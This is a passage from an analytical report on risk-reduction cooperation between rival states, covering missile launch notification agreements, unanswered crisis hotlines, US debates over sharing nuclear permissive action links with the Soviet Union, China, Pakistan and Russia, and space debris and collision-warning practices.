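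Evidence that the two sides still send the notices is less direct. Russia said in October 2023 that it was still announcing launches. Alberque and colleagues infer that both sides were complying as of May 2026 because neither had accused the other of stopping. This is reasonable evidence, since the two governments readily accuse each other. The latest published status of the hotline is from January 2020, when Russia Matters listed it as in force.

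The centers have nevertheless lost much of their message traffic. New START accounted for about two-fifths of the roughly 5,000 notices that the American center handled in 2022, and most of the rest came from multilateral agreements. After Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, the United States kept sending its own notices until June to encourage Russia to return. Operators who exchange mostly test messages and the occasional launch notice get less practice at recognizing an unusual message.

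### Two other pairs of rivals

India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, six years after promising to negotiate such an agreement. Russia and China signed a similar agreement in 2009. Russia had pressed for it because China fires most of its long-range tests north or northeast, toward Russian territory. They later extended the agreement to December 2030.

| | US-Soviet, 1988 | India-Pakistan, 2005 | Russia-China, 2009 |
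|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles covered | All intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | Ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 km fired in listed directions, and space rockets |
| Minimum notice | 24 hours | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Period covered by a notice | 4 days | 5 days | 14 days |
| Main exceptions | None | Cruise missiles, and missiles fired from submerged submarines | Two launches a year |

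India and Pakistan exchange notices through their foreign ministries and embassies, the kind of route that failed in 1995. Each complains that the other has failed to announce launches it should have. Their agreement also bans test sites within 40 kilometers of the border and requires missiles to land at least 75 kilometers from it.

On March 9, 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which crashed more than 100 kilometers inside Pakistan. The two countries' launch notification agreement did not cover cruise missiles, and India could not have given advance notice of an accident anyway. India had hotlines to Pakistan but did not use them, and it acknowledged the launch only two days later. Some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was deliberate. Warning agreements are meant to prevent this kind of danger, in which a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to suspect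 an attack, but the Indian government kept quiet when a call would have meant admitting a mistake.

### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and a second line between their defense ministries in 2008. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research on warnings about AI, lists the occasions when these lines failed. Calls to Beijing went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, and again in 2001, after the aircraft collision near Hainan. China never formally suspended the defense line, but it went unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

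The defense line works better in calm periods. The two militaries used it successfully in 2018, and China placed a call on it for the first time in 2019. Its rules require 48 hours' notice except in an emergency, which suits scheduled calls between ministers.

China may leave calls unanswered because it treats talking as a favor. The Pentagon's view that China uses military contacts to reward and punish fits Beijing's behavior in 2022, when it also canceled scheduled meetings. If the United States wants the line more than China does, silence hurts China less, and China can bargain with an offer to resume talks. Answering may also look like forgiveness. After the embassy bombing, a friendly call between presidents would have suggested that the matter was already being settled.

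Another explanation is that no Chinese official had permission to speak. Alberque and colleagues attribute some failed calls to the Communist Party's insistence on political control over direct communication with the United States. An official who answers before the leadership has decided on its position takes a serious personal risk. This would explain the silence in the first hours of the 1999 and 2001 crises at least as well as bargaining would, but it can't explain why China canceled meetings scheduled long before.

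Chinese officials also object in principle. China's 2025 white paper on arms control condemns states that create crises while calling for nuclear risk reduction. In this view, a crisis line mainly makes it safer for American forces to operate close to China, as does a rule for safe interceptions. The United States has also withheld communication, as when it stopped sending New START notices.

A launch notice needs no reply, unlike a hotline call, which the other government can refuse to answer. The sender of a notice benefits when the recipient reads it. In September 2024, China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time since 1980 and notified several countries beforehand, reportedly including the United States. The US and Chinese militaries' working group on crisis communication met again a month later.

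China has not signed a launch notification agreement with the United States. Alberque and colleagues suggest that it may fear helping American intelligence prepare to observe its tests, or drawing attention to how many it conducts. The two countries have also had less need for an agreement than Russia and China, because China rarely tests eastward and American tests in the Pacific don't approach Chinese territory. The 2024 notice did not commit China to announcing future launches.

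## Sharing nuclear weapon locks: the US debates over permissive action links

The United States has found it much harder to give rivals engineering that could help them keep control of their nuclear weapons than to tell them the date and ocean area of a launch. Most of the American debate has concerned permissive action links (PALs), coded locks meant to stop a thief or a mutinous unit from setting off a seized weapon.

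President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in June 1962. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares four occasions when American officials considered helping another nuclear power with locks or related safety technology: the Soviet Union in 1961–1963, China in 1990–1999, Pakistan in 1998–2003 and Russia in 1994–2007. The Soviet Union and Russia got help, but China and Pakistan never got the locks. Hostility can't explain this pattern, since the Soviet Union in 1962 was a far more dangerous enemy than China was in the 1990s, and Pakistan was officially a partner after 2001.

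Ding looks instead at the technology and the people who understand it. A state can share a simple safety idea in a speech, but sharing a complicated device requires engineers on both sides who already know and trust one another.

### Reasons to share and reasons to refuse

The case for sharing permissive action links is that they help prevent unauthorized launches without increasing the number or range of the recipient's weapons. A warhead fired by a rebel colonel does the same damage as one fired on a president's orders, and the country it hits may retaliate before finding out whether the launch was authorized.

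The objections are more varied, and they don't all apply to every rival. Some Americans worried about risk compensation, fearing that Moscow would run bolder alerts once it trusted its locks. Help can also look like approval. If a country builds a bomb against American wishes and then receives help from American engineers, the next government with the same ambition may conclude that Washington will eventually accept its weapons too. This objection has little force against helping the Soviet Union or China, which had the bomb before there was a treaty against spreading it. It has more force against helping Pakistan, which first tested in 1998. Even there, the concern about appearing to approve seems better founded than the concern about encouraging other countries, because governments build nuclear weapons out of fear or ambition, and it is hard to imagine one doing so to get help with locks.

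Secrecy is a more serious problem. A modern lock is part of the weapon it protects, so an engineer who explains the lock may have to reveal something about the weapon. The recipient also risks revealing secrets, since it can't easily get advice on protecting a warhead without describing the warhead.

The recipient also has to worry that a foreign lock might contain a hidden control that lets the donor disable the weapon in a war. The donor could disprove this only by opening the whole design to inspection, which is what it most wants to keep private. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security therefore arises even where nobody is checking compliance with a treaty.

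The law on sharing locks is less clear than officials have sometimes made it sound. Under the first article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the recognized nuclear powers may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear state make or acquire them. The treaty recognizes only states that had exploded a device before 1967. The Soviet Union and China qualify, but Pakistan counts as non-nuclear even though it has nuclear weapons. Lawyers can still argue over whether providing a lock helps a country make a weapon it already has. The US Atomic Energy Act is a separate obstacle because it restricts what officials may tell foreign governments about weapon design.

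Finally, an official who approves the help takes a political risk, because a photograph of American engineers in a rival's weapons laboratory might make the news. If the help prevents a theft, nobody will see that benefit.

### Telling Moscow the idea

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, openly discussed the new American locks in a speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Americans also raised the subject with Soviet scientists at a meeting of Pugwash, an international network of scientists and public figures from both blocs who talked informally about nuclear dangers, but the United States didn't supply the Soviet Union with a device.

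Ding argues that the idea alone was enough because the locks of that time were simple. A country that could build a hydrogen bomb could build a coded lock once it decided to. The news that the Americans were fitting locks may have mattered more than any technical detail, because a general who objects that a lock could fail in war is easier to overrule when the other side's generals have accepted the same risk.

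Sharing only the idea also avoided most of the objections. Soviet engineers would design every part of their own lock, so it could not contain a hidden American control. The speech revealed nothing about the inside of an American warhead. Moscow did learn something about how Washington controlled its forces in Europe, but that probably helped the United States, since it suggested that a local commander couldn't start a nuclear war by himself.

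The speech's effect on Soviet practice is harder to judge. The Communist Party had always watched its generals closely and already wanted to keep warheads from officers it didn't trust, so the Soviet Union would probably have developed some kind of lock anyway. The episode is good evidence that a simple idea is easy to share, but it gives much less reason to think that sharing this one prevented anything.

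### Why a complicated device needs engineers who know each other

Locks and other warhead safety measures became more complicated over the following decades. Ding's argument about this later period depends on tacit knowledge. A drawing or manual for a complicated device leaves out much of what its makers know, such as which tests to trust and which small faults matter, so engineers from the two countries have to spend time together to share it. But these engineers also know weapons secrets that neither government wants to reveal, and the contact could expose those secrets.

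Earlier cooperation on something less sensitive reduces the danger. Each side learns who on the other side is competent and keeps promises. The engineers also learn what their counterparts can't discuss, so they can talk about accidents at length without straying into design. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) collects the memories of Americans and Russians who did this kind of work. Lev Ryabev, a senior official in Russia's atomic energy ministry, told Siegfried Hecker, who directed the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, that persuading his own government wasn't hard because the scientists involved "knew where the boundaries lay."

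If Ding is right, enemies who have almost no contact can share simple safety measures, but they should be able to share complicated ones only where their specialists already have a relationship. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how writers on AI use nuclear history, summarizes his argument similarly and notes that it bears on calls for a "permissive action link for AI." His four cases compare as follows.

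| Case | Complicated technology? | Earlier work together | What the United States shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | No | Very little | The idea of a coded lock |
| China, 1990–1999 | Yes | Some, under tight limits | Methods for guarding nuclear material, but no locks |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Yes | Very little | Basic security help, but no advanced locks |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Yes | A great deal | Warhead safety and security practices |

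China's behavior supports the view that tacit knowledge matters in this field. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, says China regards the loss of such knowledge from one generation to the next as its greatest long-term weakness now that it has stopped full nuclear tests. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, runs its own graduate school partly for this reason. The school had 1,266 students at the end of 2021, and leaders of the weapons program supervise their research.

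Hecker thinks Chinese scientists who visited American laboratories wanted to learn how the Americans organized and carried out research more than they wanted particular facts about weapons. This complicates the case for sharing, because engineers who spend months together making warheads safer will also learn how the other side thinks, and they can't limit that knowledge to safety.

### Russia: from containers to warheads

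The Russian case fits Ding's account best. It began with the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986. Rady Ilkaev of the weapons institute at Sarov, Russia's counterpart to Los Alamos, recalled that the accident convinced most Russian weapons specialists that they needed technical safeguards as well as rules, and that the Americans were ahead on such safeguards. In November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved, a delegation under Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's atomic energy minister, came to Washington and asked for help keeping Soviet weapons safe and secure. Moscow was about to bring back huge numbers of warheads from the other Soviet republics and take many of them apart.

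Congress responded with the Nunn-Lugar program, which paid for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Its early products did not require anyone to discuss the inside of a warhead. They included accident-resistant containers, armored blankets to protect warheads from bullets, and rail cars that let guards monitor a shipment, according to *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, an account from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation that Hecker helped write.

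Ilkaev was the main Russian contact for a project to design containers for nuclear material. Jerry Freedman, who worked on it for Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, found him quick to settle the essential issues and drop the rest. In December 1992, after six months of this work, Ilkaev proposed direct, unclassified talks about warhead safety. Ding's theory would predict this sequence, in which engineers get to know each other by working on containers and then cooperate on the safety of the warheads.

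Washington was slow to answer. David Nokes of Sandia says in Hecker's roundtable that the American bureaucracy "was geared to preventing collaboration with the Russians" and that many officials still saw Russia as the enemy. Sandia's vice president, Roger Hagengruber, set aside $1 million from the laboratory's weapons budget so work could begin anyway. According to Nokes, nobody in Washington was willing to say no. The State Department agreed to joint seminars, and in July 1993 six Americans met about thirty Russians in Yekaterinburg. By the end of September the two sides had forty projects under way, worth $500,000 in total, and the Americans had dealt with several hundred Russian specialists.

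Four symposia followed between October 1993 and March 1994, covering subjects such as risk analysis and the behavior of equipment in accidents. The Russians were also worried about the reliability of their personnel. At the planning meeting in Yekaterinburg, one of them had asked Paul White of Los Alamos what to do when you can no longer count on people to obey the rules. The same fear had led the Americans to invent PALs, but in Russia it came from unpaid wages and a collapsing chain of command.

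The United States and Russia signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement (WSSX) in December 1994. It took effect in June 1995, and they renewed it for five years in 2000. CISAC counts more than a hundred joint projects under the agreement, on subjects such as accident response, wildfires near nuclear sites and the safe dismantling of warheads. The fire departments of Los Alamos and Sarov visited each other, and both towns later faced serious fires. When the Americans described a safer dismantling method they used, a Russian stood up and said, "you have just given us a gift!" According to one Russian expert, the exchanges led his country to adopt new federal regulations on weapons safety and emergency response.

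The participants wrote most of this history, and they are proud of it. The new regulations are the best evidence that WSSX changed anything in Russia, but the account of them also comes from a participant. Still, the participants were in a position to know what happened, and some of what they report embarrasses their own governments.

Two features of WSSX complicate Ding's use of it. First, none of the projects that CISAC names concerned locks, so the exchange shows that rivals can share sensitive safety practices but is weaker evidence about whether they would share a modern PAL. Second, it ended when the engineers knew each other better than they ever had. Ding follows the exchange until 2007, while CISAC says that the governments let the agreement lapse in 2005. CISAC blames Washington, which added legal and bureaucratic conditions and began to care more about arms control and transparency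 than about safety, and Moscow, which increasingly resisted having American technical staff at its nuclear sites.

Another reason, according to Hagengruber, is that companies and former officials tried to profit from the work once government funding increased, and Russia's security service grew stricter in response to what it saw as "nuclear tourism." The trust between engineers who had met in 1993 did not extend to the consultants who came later.

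### China: willing engineers and a wary government

According to Ding, China repeatedly asked the United States for help with nuclear weapon locks after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. The United States never decided whether to help, and the Cox report, a congressional report on Chinese spying, ended the discussion in 1999.

Hecker traces the story back to 1982, when Harold Agnew visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos who by then ran a private nuclear company, was the first Westerner to see the site. His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take rock samples home, and they asked him to pass on a request for help with PALs. Officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused, saying the NPT didn't allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

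The legal ground for refusing was weak because China had tested its first bomb in 1964 and so counted as a nuclear state under the treaty's definition. The officials may have had other reasons, or may have preferred a refusal that nobody would question. Ding's theory predicts a refusal in 1982, when American and Chinese weapons scientists had barely met, but the officials gave a legal reason unrelated to the difficulty of passing on know-how.

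Contacts then grew for more than a decade, mostly through Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai. In 1988 he brought five of China's weapons scientists to Los Alamos, among them Yu Min, known as the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. Yang had also invited John Hopkins, who led the laboratory's weapons program, to Lop Nur. The Tiananmen crackdown delayed that trip, but Hopkins went in June 1990 with four others. The Chinese knew that three of the four worked on foreign intelligence.

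The Americans were less open in return. When a Chinese delegation asked in 1994 to see the Nevada Test Site, the Department of Energy refused. That May, Hecker and his colleagues sent the department a white paper on working with China. They had concluded that China kept its warheads safe mainly by handling them carefully and that the warheads had few built-in safety features. They also thought that Russia might already have helped China with PALs.

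In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues visited the weapons academy's headquarters at Mianyang. The Chinese scientists were candid about many things and said they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. They didn't mention that they were conducting a test at Lop Nur that same week. Hecker cites a recent history by Hui Zhang, a researcher at Harvard, which says that test proved the principles of a more advanced warhead that later let China put several on one missile. China demonstrated a safer explosive in July 1996. The same series of tests thus produced both safer and more advanced weapons, which gives American officials a fair reason to hesitate before helping with safety.

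Hecker proposed a program that would start with basic science, which he thought was the best place to build trust, and would include weapon safety. The State Department approved cooperation only on nonproliferation and on safeguards, the methods of accounting for and guarding nuclear material. A group from six government bodies, including the Pentagon and the National Security Council, oversaw every contact. The Energy Department then brought in more of its laboratories, the Chinese brought in their civilian institutes, and the weapons scientists lost touch with each other.

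The program held five large workshops in two years, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to protect nuclear material with a single integrated system.

The Cox report led China to break off contact with the US Energy Department's laboratories for several years. A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox had begun by investigating transfers of missile technology, then turned to the weapons laboratories. It concluded that China had stolen the designs of America's most advanced warheads. The *New York Times* reported in March 1999 that the secrets had come from Los Alamos, and later admitted that its coverage had fallen short. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information by spying, which had probably sped up parts of its program, but that the information was more likely to have informed Chinese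 designs than served as a blueprint. The panel also said that contacts between laboratories could be valuable for safety and for command and control, but Congress ignored this advice.

Both sides then tried to restart the program but failed because they could not agree on how to describe the earlier cooperation. In 2004 General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research and production, wanted a senior American to state in writing that it had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who headed the agency in charge of the American weapons laboratories, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial," because the Cox report had persuaded too many people otherwise. The Obama administration didn't provide the written statement either.

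Qian's insistence was partly personal. Chinese media had spread the report's accusations, and many Chinese came to believe that the founders of their nuclear program had copied their work from the Americans. These scientists told Hecker that even their relatives and friends seemed to believe it.

Work with China's civilian nuclear institutes continued. Before the 2008 Olympics, the two countries improved security at eleven facilities that held radioactive material. They also planned a nuclear security training center near Beijing, which opened in 2016. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes workshops that Stanford ran with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2020, partly on defending against nuclear terrorism. It is unclear how much of this work reached the people who look after China's warheads. Hecker writes in one place that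 the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. In another, he writes that he isn't sure how much the weapons complex adopted, which seems the safer conclusion.

Official cooperation has since stopped, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American nonprofit, attributes to strategic competition. NTI reports that it held unofficial talks on nuclear security with Chinese organizations at the training center on July 28 and 29, 2026.

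Hecker's account supports part of Ding's theory. He too thought that the two sides should start with easy subjects, build trust and then move to warhead safety. But by 1994 engineers in both countries were willing, and the Chinese had shown Americans places that no other foreigners had seen. The engineers lacked only Washington's permission. Ding could reply that officials withheld it because the contacts were still too limited for them to trust. Sandia, though, began its work with Russia when contacts there were hardly more extensive, using its own money before Washington had reached a decision.

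Hecker isn't a neutral witness, because he wanted the program and the Cox affair damaged the laboratory he had run. But he is candid about the secret test and the spying, and he calls the security violations of Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist at the center of the scandal, "egregious."

### Pakistan: the locks stay home

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials began to worry that extremists might get hold of one, and the Bush administration debated whether to share PALs with Pakistan but decided against it. *No PALs For Paks* (2007), a post by the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis on Arms Control Wonk, quotes the *New York Times* report that revealed the decision. The reporters noted that the United States had earlier helped both France and Russia with delicate matters of nuclear security.

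The administration had several reasons to refuse. Some officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons, according to NZ Herald, and a legal analysis also went against sharing. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that the Pakistanis suspected American technology in their warheads might include a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn the weapons off. This suspicion was reasonable, whether or not it was true, because Pakistan's main fear was a war with India in which Washington might want to restrain it.

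The United States gave simpler help instead. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR, 2007) quotes the *Times* as putting the cost at almost $100 million over six years. Those six years ended in 2007, so some of the money must have been spent after 2003, the year Ding's case ends. Pakistan's Foreign Office called the *Times* article distorted and exaggerated. In a statement reproduced in Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), it said that Pakistan had been learning from other countries' best practices and that its "red lines" had always been clear.

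Physical security is easier to share than warhead locks because guards can learn to protect a building without telling the instructor what is inside. Pakistan could therefore accept American help without giving access to its warheads, and the United States could provide it without explaining how its own worked. This fits Ding's distinction between simple and complicated technology.

Pakistan is still a poor test of the theory, because other factors could also explain why the locks weren't shared. The treaty counts Pakistan as a non-nuclear state, so there was a legal case against sharing. The political objection to rewarding a new nuclear power was at its strongest. Pakistan feared that the locks would contain a hidden switch for disabling its weapons. Even if American and Pakistani engineers had been old friends, Washington might well have refused to share the locks, and Islamabad might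 have refused to accept them.

### Politics, parity and the Soviet collapse

The Russian case is the only one of the four in which complicated safety know-how was transferred, so the theory depends mostly on it. But the end of the Soviet Union produced both the contacts and the agreement. It created a danger that warheads would be stolen or mishandled, made the two governments friendlier, and persuaded Congress to pay. Mikhailov asked for help in November 1991, before most of the joint work had begun. If the Soviet Union had survived as an enemy, the containers, the symposia and WSSX might never have happened.

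The engineers' history seems to explain, more narrowly, why cooperation extended to warhead safety. Nunn-Lugar could have kept paying for containers and rail cars without anyone raising that subject, but within a year Ilkaev raised it with people he had come to know. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*, part of an archive on the joint work, credits WSSX to frank talks among experts who had learned to trust each other in earlier programs. Political change probably made cooperation possible, and personal contact then helped decide how far it went. It is hard to say more without a comparable collapse in a country that had no such contacts.

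Parity may also have mattered. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China carried out about 45. Hecker says that the Americans worked with the Russians as peers, whereas the Chinese would clearly have had more to learn. Ryabev told him that if only one side had benefited, the other would have become suspicious. In the Chinese case, the Bush administration refused to call the cooperation mutually beneficial, and the program stayed closed. In an exchange between equals, each side has something to gain and lose, which may do as much as friendship to keep both careful. Ding's cases can't separate the effects of parity and friendship, because the country whose engineers had the closest contacts was also the closest to an equal.

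If the obstacle is a lack of personal trust, a government can prepare for a later bargain by letting its scientists meet now, which is the lesson RAND draws from the PAL history. If the obstacle is inequality, more meetings won't remove it, and the leading country would do better to look for subjects its rival can teach it about. The wildfire exchanges with Sarov are a modest example.

The theory also does little to explain why sharing stops. WSSX lapsed after the engineers had worked together for a decade. The Chinese program ended in a spying scandal, though no one has proved that its participants caused it. In both cases, governments ended work that the specialists wanted to continue. Trust among engineers seems necessary for sharing complicated safety technology, but it seems to offer little protection once politicians turn against the sharing.

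Four cases are a small sample, and the United States was the potential donor in all of them. American law, party politics and fears of espionage affected each case, and another country might weigh the same choice differently. The record also has gaps. The *Times* withheld what it knew of the Pakistani story for more than three years because the Bush administration argued that disclosure could undermine the effort to secure the weapons. A government that did hand over an advanced lock would have strong reasons to keep it secret, so historians are more likely to find refusals than successes.

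Russia's help to China, if there was any, would be the most useful additional case. The two countries' weapons institutes began working together in 1992, and the head of the Chinese academy was still writing to his Russian counterparts about their long friendship in 2020. If Russia did help China with PALs by 1994, as Hecker's team thought possible, then either two years of contact was enough for Russia to share the technology or Russia worried less about its secrets than the United States did. Hecker later reviewed Russian publications and found that the two countries had worked mainly on the science behind the weapons and much less on safety and security. This makes help with PALs a little less likely, although published sources would be unlikely to mention it.

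## Space debris and anti-satellite tests

Cooperation on space debris has survived most of the political breaks that ended cooperation on warheads. American, Russian and Chinese space agencies have sat on the same technical committee since the 1990s, through the Cox report and the war in Ukraine. Most of the knowledge they share reveals little about weapons, and debris endangers every country's spacecraft. But a ban on destroying satellites in tests is one of the hardest cases to classify as either a safety measure or a capability limit.

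### A hazard nobody can aim

Space debris is any artificial object in orbit that no longer works, from a dead satellite to a fleck of metal. In low Earth orbit, the region below 2,000 kilometers, objects typically collide at about ten kilometers a second, so a piece one centimeter across can wreck a satellite. There are more than 1.2 million pieces of debris larger than that, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026). Ground stations can follow only a small fraction of them. The European Space Agency's annual survey (ESA, 2026) lists 44,964 known objects in orbit at the end of 2025, of which 16,946 were satellites, working or dead.

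Space debris can stay dangerous for decades, depending mainly on its altitude. At 400 or 500 kilometers, the thin upper air drags most fragments down within a few years, but at 850 kilometers many stay up for decades or longer. In 1978 the NASA scientist Donald Kessler warned that collisions could create fragments faster than the air removes them, leading to a chain reaction. ESA expects collisions to keep adding to the debris in low Earth orbit even if all launches stop.

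On February 10, 2009, a dead Russian military satellite, Cosmos 2251, accidentally struck Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, almost 800 kilometers up. The fragments now threaten every satellite at that height, including Chinese and European ones.

Every spacefaring state therefore has some reason to want its rivals to be careful, but less reason to be careful itself than it would have at sea. A navy that causes a collision usually damages its own ship too, while a state that owns a tenth of the satellites near some altitude bears only about a tenth of the expected damage from debris it leaves there. To avoid leaving debris, the state must use extra fuel or shorten its own mission, so it will tend to do less than would be best for everyone. The state with the most satellites, at present the United States, has the most to gain from a clean orbit.

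### The committee and its guidelines

Cooperation on debris grew out of rocket explosions in orbit. Upper stages of American Delta rockets kept blowing up because of leftover propellant, until engineers began burning it off in 1981. In 1986 the upper stage of a European Ariane rocket exploded in the same way. NASA and ESA began meeting regularly on debris the following year, and Ariane's engineers started emptying their stages in 1990. Ding's theory of warhead locks would predict that states could share this know-how easily, since the idea of getting rid of leftover fuel can be explained in a sentence.

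NASA held similar talks with other agencies. In 1993 the American, European, Japanese and Russian agencies founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC). The Chinese and Indian agencies were among those that signed its updated terms of reference (IADC, 1997). The committee now has 13 member agencies, and Australia and Spain became associate members in 2025, according to the UK Space Agency's *New members join space debris committee* (2025). Its members do joint research on topics such as shielding satellites and forecasting debris growth. Like the INCSEA reviews, the committee brings together people who do the work and has no power over them.

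The committee published its guidelines in 2002. They ask operators to:

- release as little debris as possible in normal operations
- prevent satellites and rocket stages from breaking up, for example by emptying tanks and batteries at the end of a mission
- clear the two most useful regions, so that an object in low Earth orbit comes down within 25 years and a satellite in the geostationary ring, about 36,000 kilometers up, moves out of the way when it retires
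- limit the chance of accidental collisions

They also ask operators not to destroy objects in orbit on purpose or, if they must, to do it at an altitude low enough for the fragments to fall out of orbit quickly.

The United Nations committee on the peaceful uses of outer space condensed this into seven guidelines in 2007, and the General Assembly endorsed them that December. The UN version drops the 25-year figure and asks only that objects not linger in low Earth orbit. The committee works by consensus, so the United States, Russia and China all accepted the text, including its request to avoid intentional destruction that creates long-lived debris.

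Both sets of guidelines are voluntary, so states that want binding rules have to write their own. In 2022, the US Federal Communications Commission adopted a five-year limit on how long the satellites it licenses can stay in low Earth orbit after their missions end. ESA cut the limit for its own projects from 25 years to five in 2023.

### How far operators comply

The table gives ESA's latest figures for objects that needed action to comply, excluding those whose orbits were already low enough. Each range runs from the worst year to the best in roughly the past decade.

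| Objects at the end of their missions | Tried to clear the region | Met the 25-year limit | Met a 5-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites in low Earth orbit | 20–85% | 5–85% | 5–65% |
| Rocket stages in low Earth orbit | 50–95% | 45–90% | 30–80% |
| Satellites in the geostationary ring | 85–100% | 70–90% (moved out of the ring) | Does not apply |

The share of rocket stages in low Earth orbit that operators bring down in a controlled reentry rose from 10% to over 65% in ten years. ESA still judges compliance too low to keep orbits usable in the long run. The usual compliance target is 90%, but ESA thinks it will have to approach 100%. If current practices continue, its model projects that the risk in low Earth orbit after 200 years will be four times ESA's initial target for sustainability.

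It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the guidelines. Companies that run large constellations, such as SpaceX with Starlink, fly most of their satellites so low that they fall within 25 years anyway. They fly low for commercial reasons, including faster connections. Among satellites under a ton that have retired since 2020, between 86% and 99% were in orbits that complied without any effort. Among heavier ones, only 57% will come down in time. The guidelines thus seem to have the least effect on heavier satellites, which take more fuel to dispose of and would make the most fragments if something hit them.

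Explosions show a similar weakness. Over the past twenty years, accidental breakups have averaged 9.8 a year, slightly more than the average for the whole space age, though far more objects are now in orbit. An upper stage of China's Long March 6A rocket broke up in November 2022, and another broke up on August 6, 2024, the day it launched 18 satellites for a new Chinese constellation. ESA thinks the propulsion system was probably responsible. China's space agency has been on the committee for three decades, but nobody on the committee can order a rocket maker to fix a design.

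### Passing a warning between rivals

After the 2009 collision, the US military began checking all working satellites for close approaches and sending free warnings to their operators, including Russian and Chinese ones. Radars and telescopes track objects, and computers project their paths a few days ahead. An operator who receives a warning must then decide whether the risk justifies using fuel to maneuver.

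The decision depends on how well anyone knows where the two objects will be. A simple version of the estimate is

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

Here P is the chance of a collision, R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted miss distance, and σ is the uncertainty in that distance, which the formula assumes is the same in every direction and much larger than R. If R is 10 meters, d is 500 meters and σ is 200 meters, the chance is about 1 in 18,000. Many operators move their satellites at 1 in 10,000, so this one would keep monitoring. If the other operator shares better data and σ falls to 100 meters, the chance drops to about 1 in 50 million and the pass is no longer a concern. A large uncertainty can also hide a real danger. On the day of the 2009 collision, a public forecast showed the two satellites missing each other by more than half a kilometer.

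Tracking also cannot show what an operator plans to do. If both operators move their satellites to avoid a collision, the maneuvers may themselves cause one, so the most useful message is often a short one about who will move.

The United States and China lacked such an understanding in 2021, when China's space station twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites. In July, according to an analysis in The Space Review, the Starlink satellite seems to have made a small avoidance burn at about the same time as the station, with no sign that either operator had told the other. On October 21, another Starlink satellite was climbing to its working orbit and would have passed within a kilometer of the station, which moved away nearly 19 hours beforehand.

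China complained to the United Nations that December. Hong Kong Free Press' *China slams US after space station's close encounters with Elon Musk's satellites* (2021) quotes the complaint that the incidents "constituted dangers to the life or health of astronauts." The United States replied in January 2022 that its Space Command had not estimated a significant probability of collision in either case. Both could have been right. China wrote that the second satellite was maneuvering continuously and that China didn't know its plan, which means a large σ in the formula, and a government with astronauts aboard will not wait for σ to shrink. Chinese officials then said they had emailed the American side several times after the incidents and received no answer, though it is usually China that doesn't respond.

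American law adds an obstacle. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment, a clause that Congress renews in NASA's annual funding, has barred the agency from working bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies. NASA can get an exception by certifying to Congress that the contact will not pass on sensitive technology or involve officials implicated in human rights abuses, but it must do this weeks ahead, and a collision warning is only useful within days. The clause does not stop NASA from meeting Chinese officials in multilateral bodies such as the IADC, and it does not bind the US military, which sends most of the warnings. NASA seems to treat warnings as permissible too, and in early 2021 it exchanged data with China's space agency on the orbits of their spacecraft at Mars.

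For years, when NASA saw a possible collision with a Chinese satellite, it would tell the Chinese to hold still while it moved its own. Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, said at a conference in Sydney on October 2, 2025, that the Chinese agency had written to NASA the day before, for the first time, offering to maneuver while NASA held still. *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*, a report on Drew's remarks, adds that the message suggests China can now track objects well enough to spot such risks itself. Werner (2025), in *China and U.S. take initial steps toward space-traffic coordination*, presents it as a first step after decades in which the two countries had operated satellites alongside each other. China is also building two constellations of thousands of satellites, so it has more to lose from a collision than it had in 2007.

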